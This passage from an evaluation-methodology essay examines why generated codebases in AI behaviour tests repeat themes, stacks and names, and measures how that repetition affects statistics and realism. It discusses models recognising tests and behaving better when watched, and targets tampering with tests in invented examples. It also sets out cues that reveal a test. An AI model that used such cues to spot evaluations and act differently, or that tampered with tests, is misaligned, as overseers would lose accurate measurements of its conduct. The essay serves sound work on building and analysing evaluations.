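A pass/fail check gives no extra reward for typical text, so in the formula α is zero and the exponent is 1. If training reached its ideal end point, correct solutions would keep the base model's proportions. d'Aliberti and colleagues likewise conclude that concentration comes from the way training proceeds, not from pass/fail rewards in themselves.

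Other papers attribute the problem to the training objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards, the distribution that training aims for tends to be concentrated itself. The formula shows how this could happen, since equal rewards would preserve any strong preference the base model has among correct answers.

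The effect may be modest in practice. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B that went straight from the base model to this kind of training. The version rewarded for working code kept 88% of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 kinds of task, while the version rewarded for following instructions kept 99%.

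Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much of the diversity lost by fully trained versions had consisted of wrong answers. When they compared only correct programs, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of short programming problems and 38% on another. A base model's projects might likewise look varied partly because many of them don't work, and an evaluator would have to discard those.

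This training could affect the stack more than the theme. If a model's FastAPI projects pass their tests more often than its projects in a less familiar framework, training will reward the choice of FastAPI without any feedback loop. That would be consistent with the heavy repetition of stacks, but none of these studies tracked a model's choice of framework through training.

### Training data, examples and templates

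A base model reproduces the imbalances in its training data. Public code presumably contains far more small web services than compilers, and that imbalance alone would make some themes and stacks recur.

However, trained models seem to favor common answers much more than their training text does. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state and estimated how often each state occurs in RedPajama, a public training corpus. When asked directly, the models kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. When asked for a set of states with probabilities, which is the paper's proposed remedy, Claude 4 Sonnet came close to the corpus frequencies. The model could evidently still produce the more even distribution.

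Frequency in the training data also doesn't reliably predict which option a model will favour. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied the images models use in metaphors. Their preliminary analysis found that an image's frequency in the training corpus wasn't enough on its own to predict whether models would repeat it.

Examples in the prompt can also narrow the output. Given only the opening of a metaphor about time, the base model Llama 3.1 8B compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When Fortier and colleagues added three familiar metaphors before the opening, the model became much more likely to compare time to a river or a thief. Nature-themed examples shifted its metaphors on various topics towards mist, seeds and fog. Conventional examples generally increased repetition, while unusual ones moderately reduced it.

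An evaluator who pastes the ParcelHub specification into the prompt to show the desired format may therefore get more courier systems. Even if no more courier systems appear, the specification could still steer the generator towards conventional business software.

The scenario template also makes codebases more similar, both through the parts it requires of every project and through the kinds of project that suit the scenario. For instance, a scenario about production credentials fits most easily into a web service with a database, so the generator may seldom write a compiler even where the template allows one. None of these studies varied a scenario template and compared the resulting codebases. An evaluator could easily do this by generating one batch with the template and another from the bare request for a project.

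### Testing the typicality account

Base models are usually more varied than trained ones, as expected if typical text in preference data were the main cause of mode collapse. But if it were, most of the variety would also disappear during preference training, and the observed timing of the loss fits that much less well.

Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by Tulu 3 70B, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The diversity score was 100% minus the average embedding similarity. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the loss occurred before preference training.

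The data used for fine-tuning seems to matter a lot. Olmo 3 has a Think version, whose example answers came from two other models, and an Instruct version with more varied sources. Karouzos and colleagues found that Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and a further 4% in preference training, while Instruct lost 38% and 23% in the same stages. Both ended with slightly more than a third of the original diversity. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built the Instruct version on top of the fine-tuned Think version.

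The typicality account could still hold if the bias entered earlier, through the example answers used to train Think. Other language models wrote those answers, and if preference training had already made those models favour typical text, Olmo would learn to favour it too. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

Base models may be less varied than they look. Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening of a metaphor, to imitate an assistant. The Llama 3.1 base model then compared time to a river in 87% of samples, and the OLMo 3 base model compared it to a thief in 85%. Neither model had been fine-tuned or preference-trained. So base(y) was already sharply peaked for this kind of prompt, which leaves less for preference training to explain.

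Fine-tuning then strengthened existing peaks much more easily than it created new ones. When Fortier and colleagues added one example of a model's most common image to the training data, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of later metaphors, depending on the topic. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, though five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor did. These results come from fairly small models writing metaphors on five topics. The researchers saw similar patterns when they asked models to name a sorting algorithm, which is a little closer to software.

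The typicality account also has trouble explaining why related models have different favourites. When responses are equal in quality, a larger exponent makes the most probable one more dominant but can never replace it with another. If both base models had the same favourite feature-flag service, stronger sharpening could explain why Fable 5 was more consistent in its choice than Opus 4.8. It couldn't explain why SQLAlchemy replaced SQLModel as the leading database library between Amplifying's two editions. The newer base model may have had a different favourite from the start, but Anthropic doesn't publish its base models, so outsiders can't check.

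Llama 3.1 8B is a cleaner case because its base model is public. Fortier and colleagues compared the images used most often by the base model, their own fine-tuned version and Meta's fully trained one. For some topics the most common image changed, although all three models share the same base. Small differences in quality or different example answers could cause such a change. Where developers also use pass/fail rewards, chance may matter too. If a small early lead tends to grow, two training runs from the same base model could end up producing different solutions most often because different ones happened to come up in the first few batches.

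## What repetition reveals and what it costs an evaluation

### How weak clues add up

Suppose a generator writes a booking, delivery or inventory service on FastAPI and PostgreSQL 30% of the time, while only 3% of real back-end projects fit that description. (Both figures are invented for illustration.) Finding this combination in a project favours "generated" over "real" by 10 to 1. Its absence is slight evidence that the project is real, with a ratio of about 0.72 to 1, because 70% of generated projects and 97% of real ones lack it.

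Each of these figures is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. If the projects are independent, an observer can multiply the ratios. In a set of 20 from this generator, about six projects should have the combination and 14 should lack it, which gives:

`(0.30 / 0.03)^6 × (0.70 / 0.97)^14 ≈ 1,000,000 × 0.0104 ≈ 10,400`

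So finding the combination in six of the 20 projects favours "generated" by about 10,000 to 1, after allowing for the 14 without it. If none had it, the evidence would favour "real" by about 680 to 1.

To turn the ratio into a probability, the observer also needs to know how common generated sets are. If one set in 1,000 is generated, a set with six matches in 20 projects is about 91% likely to be generated. If generated projects are equally rare, a single project with one match is about 1% likely to be generated.

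The calculation is very sensitive to the share in real projects. If that share were 10% instead of 3%, each match would count for 3 to 1, and the total for the set would fall from about 10,400 to about 22. The share is easy to underestimate, partly because real users also have models write their projects. If a fifth of real projects came from this generator, the share would rise to 8.4%, and each match would count for only 3.6 to 1.

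Dependence between projects weakens the evidence too. Suppose the evaluator wrote ten specifications and had the generator build each one twice. The six matches would then count as three independent ones and the other 14 projects as seven, so the ratio would shrink to its square root, about 100 to 1. Real projects can also be dependent. Twenty repositories from one company might share a stack because it is the company's standard, and a figure for all real projects would then be the wrong comparison.

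Clues within a single project also overlap, because the choice of framework affects many smaller choices. An observer who searches a set for anything that recurs will probably find something, even among real projects. The calculation is valid only if the observer chose the combination in advance or tested it on new projects.

### Who can see the whole set

A human reviewer who opens 20 projects side by side can do this calculation roughly. That usually does no harm, because the reviewer already knows a model wrote them. Recognition threatens the evaluation when the target can use it.

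A classifier, a program trained to label projects as generated or real, can learn the typical shares from many examples and combine the clues. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar detector for invented business records, which looks for signs such as numbered variants of a name and timestamps that advance in identical steps. The identical steps are visible only when several timestamps are compared. The detector flagged 55.2% of the records at first and none after the developers tuned their generator.

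That improvement is limited because the developers used the detector's results to decide what to fix next. They removed the signs that this detector looks for, and a different detector might find others. They also work for the company that offers the generator as a service, and the improvement was in business records, not codebases.

A model could also learn the patterns if its developer trains it on transcripts of earlier tests or on published scenarios. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bloom* that models could become more aware of being tested if scenarios from their tool end up in future training data. Repetition would probably make the patterns easier to learn, because a hundred scenarios with the same engineer and stack give a model a hundred examples of one pattern, whereas varied scenarios would give it few examples of each.

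An agent that keeps notes between sessions could notice the repetition without any training. If the evaluator runs ParcelHub, ClinicFlow and StockPilot one after another without clearing the agent's memory, the agent may have notes on a Maya in each of the first two when it finds another in the third. The evaluator can prevent this by clearing the memory before every run.

A target in a fresh context sees only one project, so it can't count anything across the set and can use only patterns it has already learned. Even if it knew the 30% and 3% shares exactly, a target that expected one session in 100 to be a test would raise its estimate to only about 9% after seeing the combination. This calculation assumes that every generated project is a test and no real project is.

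Models also probably can't describe their own habits this accurately, since the ones Twist and colleagues tested seldom used the programming language they ranked highest. A model might still recognise a familiar project even if it can't list its own preferences.

### Evaluation awareness and the realism win rate

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make the measured rate of misconduct too low. Souly and colleagues distinguish between awareness caused by the task and awareness caused by the environment. For example, a chance to sabotage safety research is a task that may look like a test however well the evaluator builds the scenario, while a fake-looking tool reply is a flaw in the environment. A familiar codebase is an environmental cue. If every project in a set also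 has production credentials left in the open, the task becomes familiar too.

Researchers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. In the simulated research tasks of Souly and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Yet the Opus model was slightly better at telling these tests from real use when asked directly. Counting unprompted mentions can therefore miss much of a model's ability to recognize tests.

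The *realism win rate* is meant to capture some of what such counts miss. The judge model sees pairs of test and real transcripts, as in the study by Kissane and colleagues, and the rate is the share of pairs in which it ranks the test transcript as more realistic. A judge that guessed would produce a rate of 50%. Ahlqvist and colleagues use an instance of the target itself as the judge. They regard unprompted mentions as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to pick out the test when asked as closer to an upper bound. This is reasonable, because the judge knows that one of the two transcripts is a test and can compare it with a real one, while the target has neither advantage when it is working on a task.

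DISH is meant to make coding tests more realistic by running the target inside a real *harness*, the software around a coding agent's model. According to Meridian Labs' *Dish* documentation, the target then gets the same system prompt, tools and context format as in production, instead of ones the auditor invents. The table shows the realism win rate for five targets with the standard Petri auditor and with DISH.

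| Target | Standard Petri | With DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Ahlqvist and colleagues wrote 12 test instructions and added a rephrased version of each, so the set was small and its items were not fully independent. Even with DISH, Opus 4.8 picked out the test in 97% of pairs. Targets also mentioned being tested roughly as often with DISH as without it.

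Some of the remaining gap could come from the tasks, since most of the instructions set up high-stakes situations that coding agents rarely meet. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor re-create each session. They tested DISH and a second method, in which the target criticises the auditor's planned actions, by comparing each re-creation with the original. Neither method alone reached 20% on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the environments still showed many signs of being simulated even when the tasks were real.

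The realism win rate doesn't measure repetition across a set, because each pair contains only one test transcript. A method that raises the win rate could even increase repetition. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a fixed collection of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, which raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% over 50 audits, ten for each of five test instructions. The collection included codebases that closely matched the instructions, such as one with a real bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, so audits that start from the same instruction could easily use the same codebase.

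None of the studies discussed here shows a judge a whole generated set and asks whether it comes from a generator. Kissane and colleagues came closest, in an experiment they later abandoned, by asking a judge to find one test transcript among many real ones. Reading so many long transcripts was costly, and they suspected that the judge was exploiting similarities among the real ones. In a trial with chat transcripts, for instance, the judge mentioned that the test was much longer than the others. So a judge can use patterns that only appear across several transcripts, although here it was the real transcripts that resembled each other.

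An evaluator could adapt this by giving a judge ten generated codebases and ten real ones in two unlabelled groups, then checking whether the judge identifies the generated group more reliably than it identifies a single generated codebase. The real codebases would have to come from many teams, or the judge might mistake them for the repetitive group.

### How similar scenarios reduce the information in a set

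Repetition weakens an evaluation statistically even if no target notices it. Suppose a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten families, each with five variations of one codebase. If a target tampers with the test in one version of ParcelHub, it will probably do so in the other four. Running all five then gives less information than running five unrelated projects.

The loss depends on the number of scenarios in a family, m, and on the correlation ρ (rho) between results from the same family. At ρ = 0, two scenarios in a family are no more alike in outcome than any other two, and at ρ = 1 they always have the same outcome. The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of an average:

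`design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ`

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the 1 is the scenario's own contribution to the variance, and each of its m − 1 siblings adds ρ. With families of five and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3. The 50 scenarios therefore provide about as much information as 50 / 3, or about 17, independent ones.

The next table applies this to a target that tampers with the tests in 40% of the 50 scenarios. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the average for a set of this size and the true rate.

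| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 6.9 points |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 28 | 9.3 points |
| 0.5 | 3 | 17 | 12.0 points |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 15.5 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. An evaluator who ignored the families would report a range of 26% to 54%. With ρ at 0.5, the range should be 16% to 64%.

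#### Calculating the error from the results

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate this error directly from the results, without first estimating ρ. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the differences within each family, and squares each family's total. The *clustered standard error* is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of scenarios.

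Suppose the ten families have 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 cases of tampering. The average is two per family, so the differences from the average are 3, 3, 2, 0, 0, −1, −1, −2, −2 and −2. Their squares add up to 36, the square root of which is 6, and dividing 6 by 50 gives 0.12, or 12 points. *evalci*, a Python library released in 2026, has functions for this kind of calculation.

Miller measured the adjustment's effect on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic models. The adjustment multiplied the standard error by 3.05 in DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, but only by 1.10 in RACE-H, which has the same structure with fewer questions per passage. The factor was 1.88 in MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Applying the design effect formula to that factor gives a ρ of about 0.3. The example's ρ of 0.5 is therefore plausible, but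 these results don't establish it, particularly because the benchmarks measure correct answers and not an agent's conduct in a codebase.

Even the clustered error is unreliable with ten families, since it is based on only ten totals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the central limit theorem, the usual justification for such formulas, are inadequate for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, and an evaluator with ten families could print all ten totals.

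#### More runs and comparisons between targets

Running the target more often in the same projects reduces the variance of its average score only up to a limit. Miller divides this variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from chance differences between runs, and repeated runs reduce only the second. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions or, in this case, more projects.

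Families also make it harder to tell two targets apart. Under the assumptions of another of Miller's examples, 50 independent scenarios are enough to detect a difference of about 13 percentage points four times out of five. If clustering makes the set worth only 17 independent scenarios, the difference has to be about 23 points. These examples assume that scores don't vary by chance between runs, so a real behavioural test would probably need even larger differences.

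#### When repeated themes count as families

An evaluator who sends the same prompt a hundred times gets a hundred independent samples from the generator. In its summary of Miller's paper, Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation, which here is the individual call. So if the evaluator only wants to know how often a target misbehaves in projects from this generator and prompt, the ordinary standard error is correct, even if 40 of the projects are booking systems.

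However, evaluators usually want to know about real projects, and more calls to the same generator may not make their estimates more accurate for those projects. Suppose a target misbehaves in 40% of projects with the FastAPI combination and in 10% of all others. If the combination makes up 30% of a generated set, the overall rate is 19%. At the real share of 3%, the rate would be 10.9%. Ten thousand more generated projects would make the 19% estimate more precise but no closer to 10.9%. An evaluator who knew the real shares (the reference distribution) could correct the estimate by weighting the results, but weighting can't supply results for themes that the generator never wrote.

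Clustered standard errors don't remove this bias. They help when the families are a fair sample of a wider range of projects, and Miller's method assumes that clusters are drawn independently. Ten families with different themes but the same stack and the same Maya don't fully meet that condition. Repeating the whole evaluation doesn't reveal the problem either, because the next set will come from the same generator and probably contain the same patterns. The two sets' results could then agree closely because of those shared patterns.

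### Bloom's diversity setting

Bloom creates families on purpose. Its diversity setting is the share of scenarios that start from a separate idea. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a suite has 50 tests and a diversity of 0.2, so the model writes ten base scenarios and then four slight variations of each, which makes ten families of five. The statistical example above has the same structure, but Gupta and colleagues don't report ρ, so the figure of 17 independent scenarios can't be applied to Bloom.

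The diversity setting controls the number of families but not how different they are. At the highest setting, 50 requests for a back-end project might produce 50 separate ideas, 20 of them for booking systems.

After a run, another model (the meta-judge) rates the diversity of the whole suite from 1 to 10. To check these ratings, Gupta and colleagues generated six suites of 50 conversations that tested whether Sonnet 4 would encourage a user's delusions. They gave each suite a different diversity setting and withheld the setting from the meta-judge. The ratings followed the settings closely, and each of the less diverse suites received the same score in all three repetitions.

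This is one of the few cases where a model judged a whole set instead of a single transcript or pair. But the task was easy because a low setting fills the suite with slightly altered copies. The experiment also used conversations without any code, so it doesn't show whether the meta-judge would notice that 50 separately invented codebases all use FastAPI.

Gupta and colleagues also compared repeated runs with altered versions, running each of 50 scenarios five times and then running ten families of five variations. In both cases, scenarios with a very high or very low average score for the behaviour gave consistent results, while those in the middle varied a lot. Part of this pattern comes from the 1-to-10 scale, because an average near either end leaves little room for variation. Still, testing only one version of each base scenario would be risky, because a family in the middle of the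 scale could give quite different results depending on which version the evaluator ran.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer implementation of the tool, replaces the single diversity number with two settings, one for how many independent scenarios to generate and one for which variations to apply to each. Five base scenarios with two variations each make 15 tests, counting the originals. One ready-made variation, called noise, changes an unimportant detail such as the name of the user or a tool. Another adds emotional pressure to the request. Evaluators can also describe their own variations, such as a user who claims to be an executive.

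The separation makes the results easier to interpret. With a single diversity number, an evaluator knows that two scenarios are related but may have to compare them to find the difference. Petri Bloom records the variation's name with each scenario. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, the record has no separate field for the base scenario, so an evaluator who wants clustered standard errors should also note which scenarios share a base.

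### Varying one factor on purpose

Some evaluations need scenarios that are almost identical. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a target tampers with tests less often when the user forbids it. It is usually better to write 50 projects and run each one with and without the prohibition, keeping every other file and instruction the same. If the evaluator instead wrote 50 projects with the prohibition and 50 different ones without it, any difference in the results could come partly from the projects.

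In an invented set of results from 50 projects, the target tampers in both versions of 12 projects and in neither version of 26. It tampers only when the user says nothing in ten projects, and only when the user forbids it in two. The tampering rate is therefore 44% when the user says nothing and 28% when the user forbids it, a difference of 16 points. If the evaluator treats the two groups of runs as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −3 to 35 points, so there might be no effect. If the evaluator calculates the difference within each project, as Miller recommends, the interval is about 3 to 29 points.

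The paired calculation is more precise because the two versions of a project tend to have the same outcome, and whatever makes one project more tempting than another cancels out. The correlation within families that made the overall rate less certain therefore helps in this comparison. A set can be good for measuring the effect of an instruction even if it is poor for measuring how often the target misbehaves overall.

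The number of different projects limits what an evaluator can conclude. If the evaluator tests only ParcelHub and runs both versions many times, a clear difference shows that the instruction changes the target's behaviour in ParcelHub. To claim that it does so more generally, the evaluator needs many projects that differ in theme and stack. An effect measured in 50 FastAPI services could be different in a compiler. A causal effect also doesn't show how common the behaviour is in real use, because that depends on how often users forbid the change and what their projects look like.

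Souly and colleagues built their scenarios for this kind of comparison. Each scenario combines four factors: the goal of the research, the activity, whether the research threatens to replace the target, and whether the target works alone or with a user. For example, they ran the safety-research tasks with and without the replacement threat, and swapped the safety goals for general ones such as better performance in maths. They concluded that refusals by Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 depended mainly on the goal of the research.

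Souly and colleagues also show how a comparison can go wrong when a model simulates the environment. The auditor had instructions to look for misconduct, and it sometimes made the harmless tasks more troubling. It changed a task about improving a model's maths into one about training models to solve homework problems instead of giving educational advice, and targets sometimes refused the altered task. The tasks being compared then differed in more than their research goal. Souly and colleagues added versions that put less pressure on the auditor to find problems.

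They tested the replacement threat in general research only in these low-pressure versions, while the safety-research tasks kept the original pressure. Any difference in the threat's effect between the two kinds of research could therefore come from either the research goal or the pressure. To separate them, an evaluator would have to run every combination of goal, threat and pressure, which takes eight versions of each scenario if each factor has two values.

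Exact control is generally difficult in simulated environments, and Gupta and colleagues advise against relying on Bloom's automated generation when two tests must differ by exactly one word. Codebases stored as real files are easier to control. The evaluator can have the generator write ParcelHub once, copy the folder, change one sentence in the README, and run a file comparison to confirm that nothing else differs. Each version should start in a fresh context with an empty memory, because a target that remembered the first copy would have an obvious reason to suspect the second.

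## Counting themes, stacks, layouts and names across a set

An evaluator who creates families of scenarios on purpose knows how many there are, but has to search the finished codebases for any repetition the generator introduced unprompted. The most direct way is to record the same features for every codebase and count how often each value occurs. Most of the measures for summarising such counts come from ecology, where researchers use them to describe how many species live in an area and how unevenly the animals are divided among those species.

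### One row per codebase

The evaluator first turns each codebase into a table row, with one column per feature. The row for ParcelHub might look like this.

| Feature | Where to find it | ParcelHub's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | README and main code | Delivery tracking |
| Languages | Lines of code in each language | Python 91%, SQL 9% |
| Dependencies | Manifest file | FastAPI, SQLAlchemy, pytest and others |
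| Layout | File tree | `app/routers`, `app/models`, `app/services` |
| Identifiers | Parsed source code | `Shipment`, `get_shipment` |
| People | Commits, README, comments, sample data | Maya (lead engineer) |

A manifest file, such as `pyproject.toml` in Python or `package.json` in JavaScript, lists the packages that a project uses directly. It's better to count from this list than from the lock file, which also includes those packages' dependencies, so one framework can add dozens of entries. Some entries also need merging, such as `psycopg2` and `psycopg2-binary`, which are the same PostgreSQL driver.

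The evaluator should replace project names in directory paths with a placeholder before comparing layouts. Otherwise, `src/parcelhub/models` and `src/clinicflow/models` will count as two layouts, even though they differ only in the project's name.

Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) give a method for measuring identifiers across whole repositories in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*. They skipped folders for dependencies, builds, caches and generated code, then used a parser to extract the names of functions, parameters and variables, counting each name once per file. From these they calculated 27 numbers per repository, such as the average length of function names and the share written in `snake_case` (lower-case words joined by underscores).

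Those numbers describe naming style but not the names themselves. An evaluator looking for repetition should record each name both as written and with the project's main noun replaced by a placeholder, so that `get_shipment_by_id` and `get_appointment_by_id` match.

The evaluator should record each person's role next to their name, because the role seems to affect which name a model generates. The evaluator should ignore names that a library such as Faker produces at runtime, since they come from the library's lists and not from the generator.

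The theme is the hardest feature to extract, because no file states it in a standard form. The evaluator can write a fixed list of themes before looking at the generated projects, then have a model assign one to each project and a person check the labels. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a security study of construction software, describes the software that belongs in each of its categories and gives an example of a cue for recognising it. Definitions like these would help the model and the person apply the same rule. The evaluator should also mix real projects in with the generated ones before labelling, so that any mistakes in the labels affect both groups.

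### Top share, entropy and the effective number

Suppose a set of 20 projects contains 12 booking systems, three inventory systems, two delivery trackers, a chat service, a compiler and a game. The set has six themes, and the most common one makes up 60% of the projects.

These two figures leave out most of the distribution. Shannon entropy uses all of it. If p is the share of projects with a given theme, the entropy H is the sum over all themes:

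`H = −Σ p × ln(p)`

Here H is 1.27. It would be zero if all the projects had the same theme and 1.79 if the six themes were equally common. H is easier to interpret when converted to an *effective number*, the number of equally common themes that would give the same score. For entropy this is exp(H), or about 3.6.

The Simpson index is the sum of the squared shares, used earlier as the chance that two projects match. It allows the same project to be picked twice. As *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) notes, economists call the same measure the Herfindahl index. In the example it is:

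`0.60² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.40`

With k equally common themes, the chance of a match would be 1/k, so a chance of 0.40 gives an effective number of 1/0.40, or 2.5 themes. The earlier figure of about 14 equally common names in generated fiction comes from the same calculation.

Both effective numbers belong to a family called the Hill numbers, after the ecologist Mark Hill. The formula has a setting q, the order, which controls how much the common values count:

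`D(q) = (Σ p^q)^(1 / (1 − q))`

At q = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its value approaches exp(H) as q approaches 1. As q grows without limit, the value approaches 1 divided by the top share.

| Order q | Equivalent measure | Value for the 20 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of themes | 6 |
| 1 | exp(entropy) | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1 / Simpson index | 2.5 |
| Infinity | 1 / top share | 1.7 |

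The number of themes shows how many kinds of project the evaluation covers, although three of the six here have only one project each. The top share shows how far one theme dominates the average result. Booking systems make up 60% of this set, so if a target behaves unusually in them, that will affect most of the results. Entropy gives rare themes more weight than the Simpson figure does, so it is more useful to an evaluator who wants some unusual projects in the set.

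The Simpson figure can also be read as an effective sample size. If a target always behaved the same way in projects with the same theme, and independently across themes, the 20 projects would give as much information as 2.5 independent ones. This is the design effect with ρ at 1, extended to families of unequal size. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) shows more generally that a family of formulas for effective sample size are Hill numbers.

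Different orders can rank two sets differently. A set with five projects in each of four themes scores 4 at every order. It has fewer themes than the example, but higher effective numbers by entropy and Simpson. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of these measures, recommends using all the orders. An evaluator can report the four orders in the table or just print the counts.

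All of these figures depend on how finely the theme list divides projects. If the list had separate entries for clinic, restaurant and hotel bookings, and the 12 booking systems were split evenly among them, the Simpson figure would rise from 2.5 to 6.25 without any change to the projects, so the evaluator should fix the list in advance. This sensitivity reflects a general limit of Hill numbers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that they don't account for similarity between categories, so a clinic booking system counts as being as different from a hotel booking system as from a compiler. Embedding-based scores are meant to account for that similarity.

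*Formal Disco* (2026) applies this kind of counting to generated code. Its system generates programs with machine-checked proofs and tracks the entropy of four features, including method size and loop pattern. After several rounds of training on its own output, an open model (Qwen 2.5-Coder) produced programs with higher entropy than the initial set from Claude models on almost every measure. But the system was built to raise the entropy of these four features, and the result doesn't show whether the programs also became more varied in ways it didn't track, such as their purpose.

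### Counting features together

A set can look varied in every column and still repeat the same combinations. Suppose 100 projects cover ten themes and ten stacks, with ten projects for each theme and ten for each stack. Each column has an effective number of 10, the maximum for ten values. But if every booking system uses FastAPI, every inventory system uses Django, and so on, the set contains only 10 of the 100 possible combinations of theme and stack.

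An evaluator can detect a link between theme and stack by treating each combination of the two as a single value and calculating the effective number of combinations, which here is also 10. The evaluator then compares this with the number expected if theme and stack were unrelated, which is lower than 100 because some combinations would occur more than once by chance and others not at all. To estimate it, the evaluator can shuffle the stack column, so that each project gets another project's stack, and count the distinct combinations again. Repeating this many times gives an average of about 67 for this set, compared with the 10 observed.

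The fixed pairs of theme and stack make it impossible to separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. If a target tampers with tests more often in the booking systems, the cause could be the booking theme or FastAPI.

Some pairing is realistic. Machine-learning projects mostly use Python, and Amplifying's results suggest that a framework determines some of a project's smaller choices. The shuffled sets therefore show whether features are linked, but judging whether the links are too strong requires a comparison with real projects.

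Combining too many features hides repetition. ParcelHub, ClinicFlow and StockPilot have the same stack, layout and engineer but different themes, so a count that combines all four features shows no repetition. With six or seven features combined, nearly every project in any set would be unique. It makes more sense to choose a few pairs of features in advance, such as theme with stack and stack with layout.

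### Overlap in dependencies, paths and files

A project has one main theme but many dependencies and directories, so a simple count of values doesn't work well for the latter two. Two projects may share most of their packages without having identical lists. The Jaccard index, which Wu and colleagues used to compare algorithms, can measure this overlap.

Before calculating it, the evaluator should remove framework boilerplate (the files, folders and packages that come with the framework), because real projects share this too. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that 70% of the code on GitHub consists of clones of files created earlier.

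Many frameworks have a command that creates an empty starter project. The evaluator can run it with the right version and remove whatever matches the starter project from every codebase. This removes only what the framework supplies, so if every FastAPI project also has a `services` folder that FastAPI doesn't require, the folder stays in the comparison.

Counting packages that normally accompany a framework can raise the index considerably. Suppose ParcelHub and ClinicFlow both depend on FastAPI, Pydantic, Uvicorn, SQLAlchemy and pytest, while ParcelHub also uses HTTPX and ClinicFlow uses Celery. They share five of seven distinct packages, for an index of 0.71. Pydantic and Uvicorn normally accompany FastAPI, so the first three packages amount to one choice, which the stack column already records. Without those three, the projects share two of four packages, and the index falls to 0.50.

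In *code_transformed*, a study of how language models affect coding style, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) set the index to 1 when both lists are empty and to 0 when only one is. Under this rule, two projects with no dependencies left after cleaning would count as identical, which would make the set look more repetitive than it is. It would be better to leave such pairs out and report how many there were.

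The average over all pairs can hide clusters. If ten projects in a set of 20 have identical dependencies and the other ten share none with any other project, 45 of the 190 pairs score 1 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.24. The average would be the same if every pair scored 0.24. An evaluator should look at the whole spread of scores, or at least count the pairs above some high value.

#### Finding near-duplicate files with MinHash

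The same index can compare files. The evaluator splits each file into short overlapping runs of tokens and treats it as a set of these runs. Comparing every pair is difficult because there are so many. A set of 100 projects with 50 files each has 5,000 files and about 12.5 million pairs.

MinHash estimates the Jaccard index from a short summary of each file. It uses hash functions, which turn any piece of text into an effectively random number. For each hash function, the summary keeps only the smallest number that any run in the file produces.

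Suppose the first file contains runs a, b and c, and the second contains b, c and d. The files share two of four distinct runs, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. The table shows invented results from four hash functions.

| Hash function | a | b | c | d | Smallest in first file | Smallest in second file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | No |
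| 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | No |

The smallest numbers match for two of the four functions, so the estimate is 0.5. This works because each of the four runs is equally likely to get the smallest number overall. The two files have the same minimum only when that run is b or c, which both files contain. So the chance of a match equals the Jaccard index.

Four functions would usually give a much rougher estimate than this, but with 128 the standard error is at most 0.044. The evaluator can also avoid most of the 12.5 million comparisons by splitting each 128-number summary into 16 blocks of eight and comparing only files that match on at least one whole block. Two files with an index of 0.8 have about a 95% chance of being compared, while two with an index of 0.3 have about a 0.1% chance.

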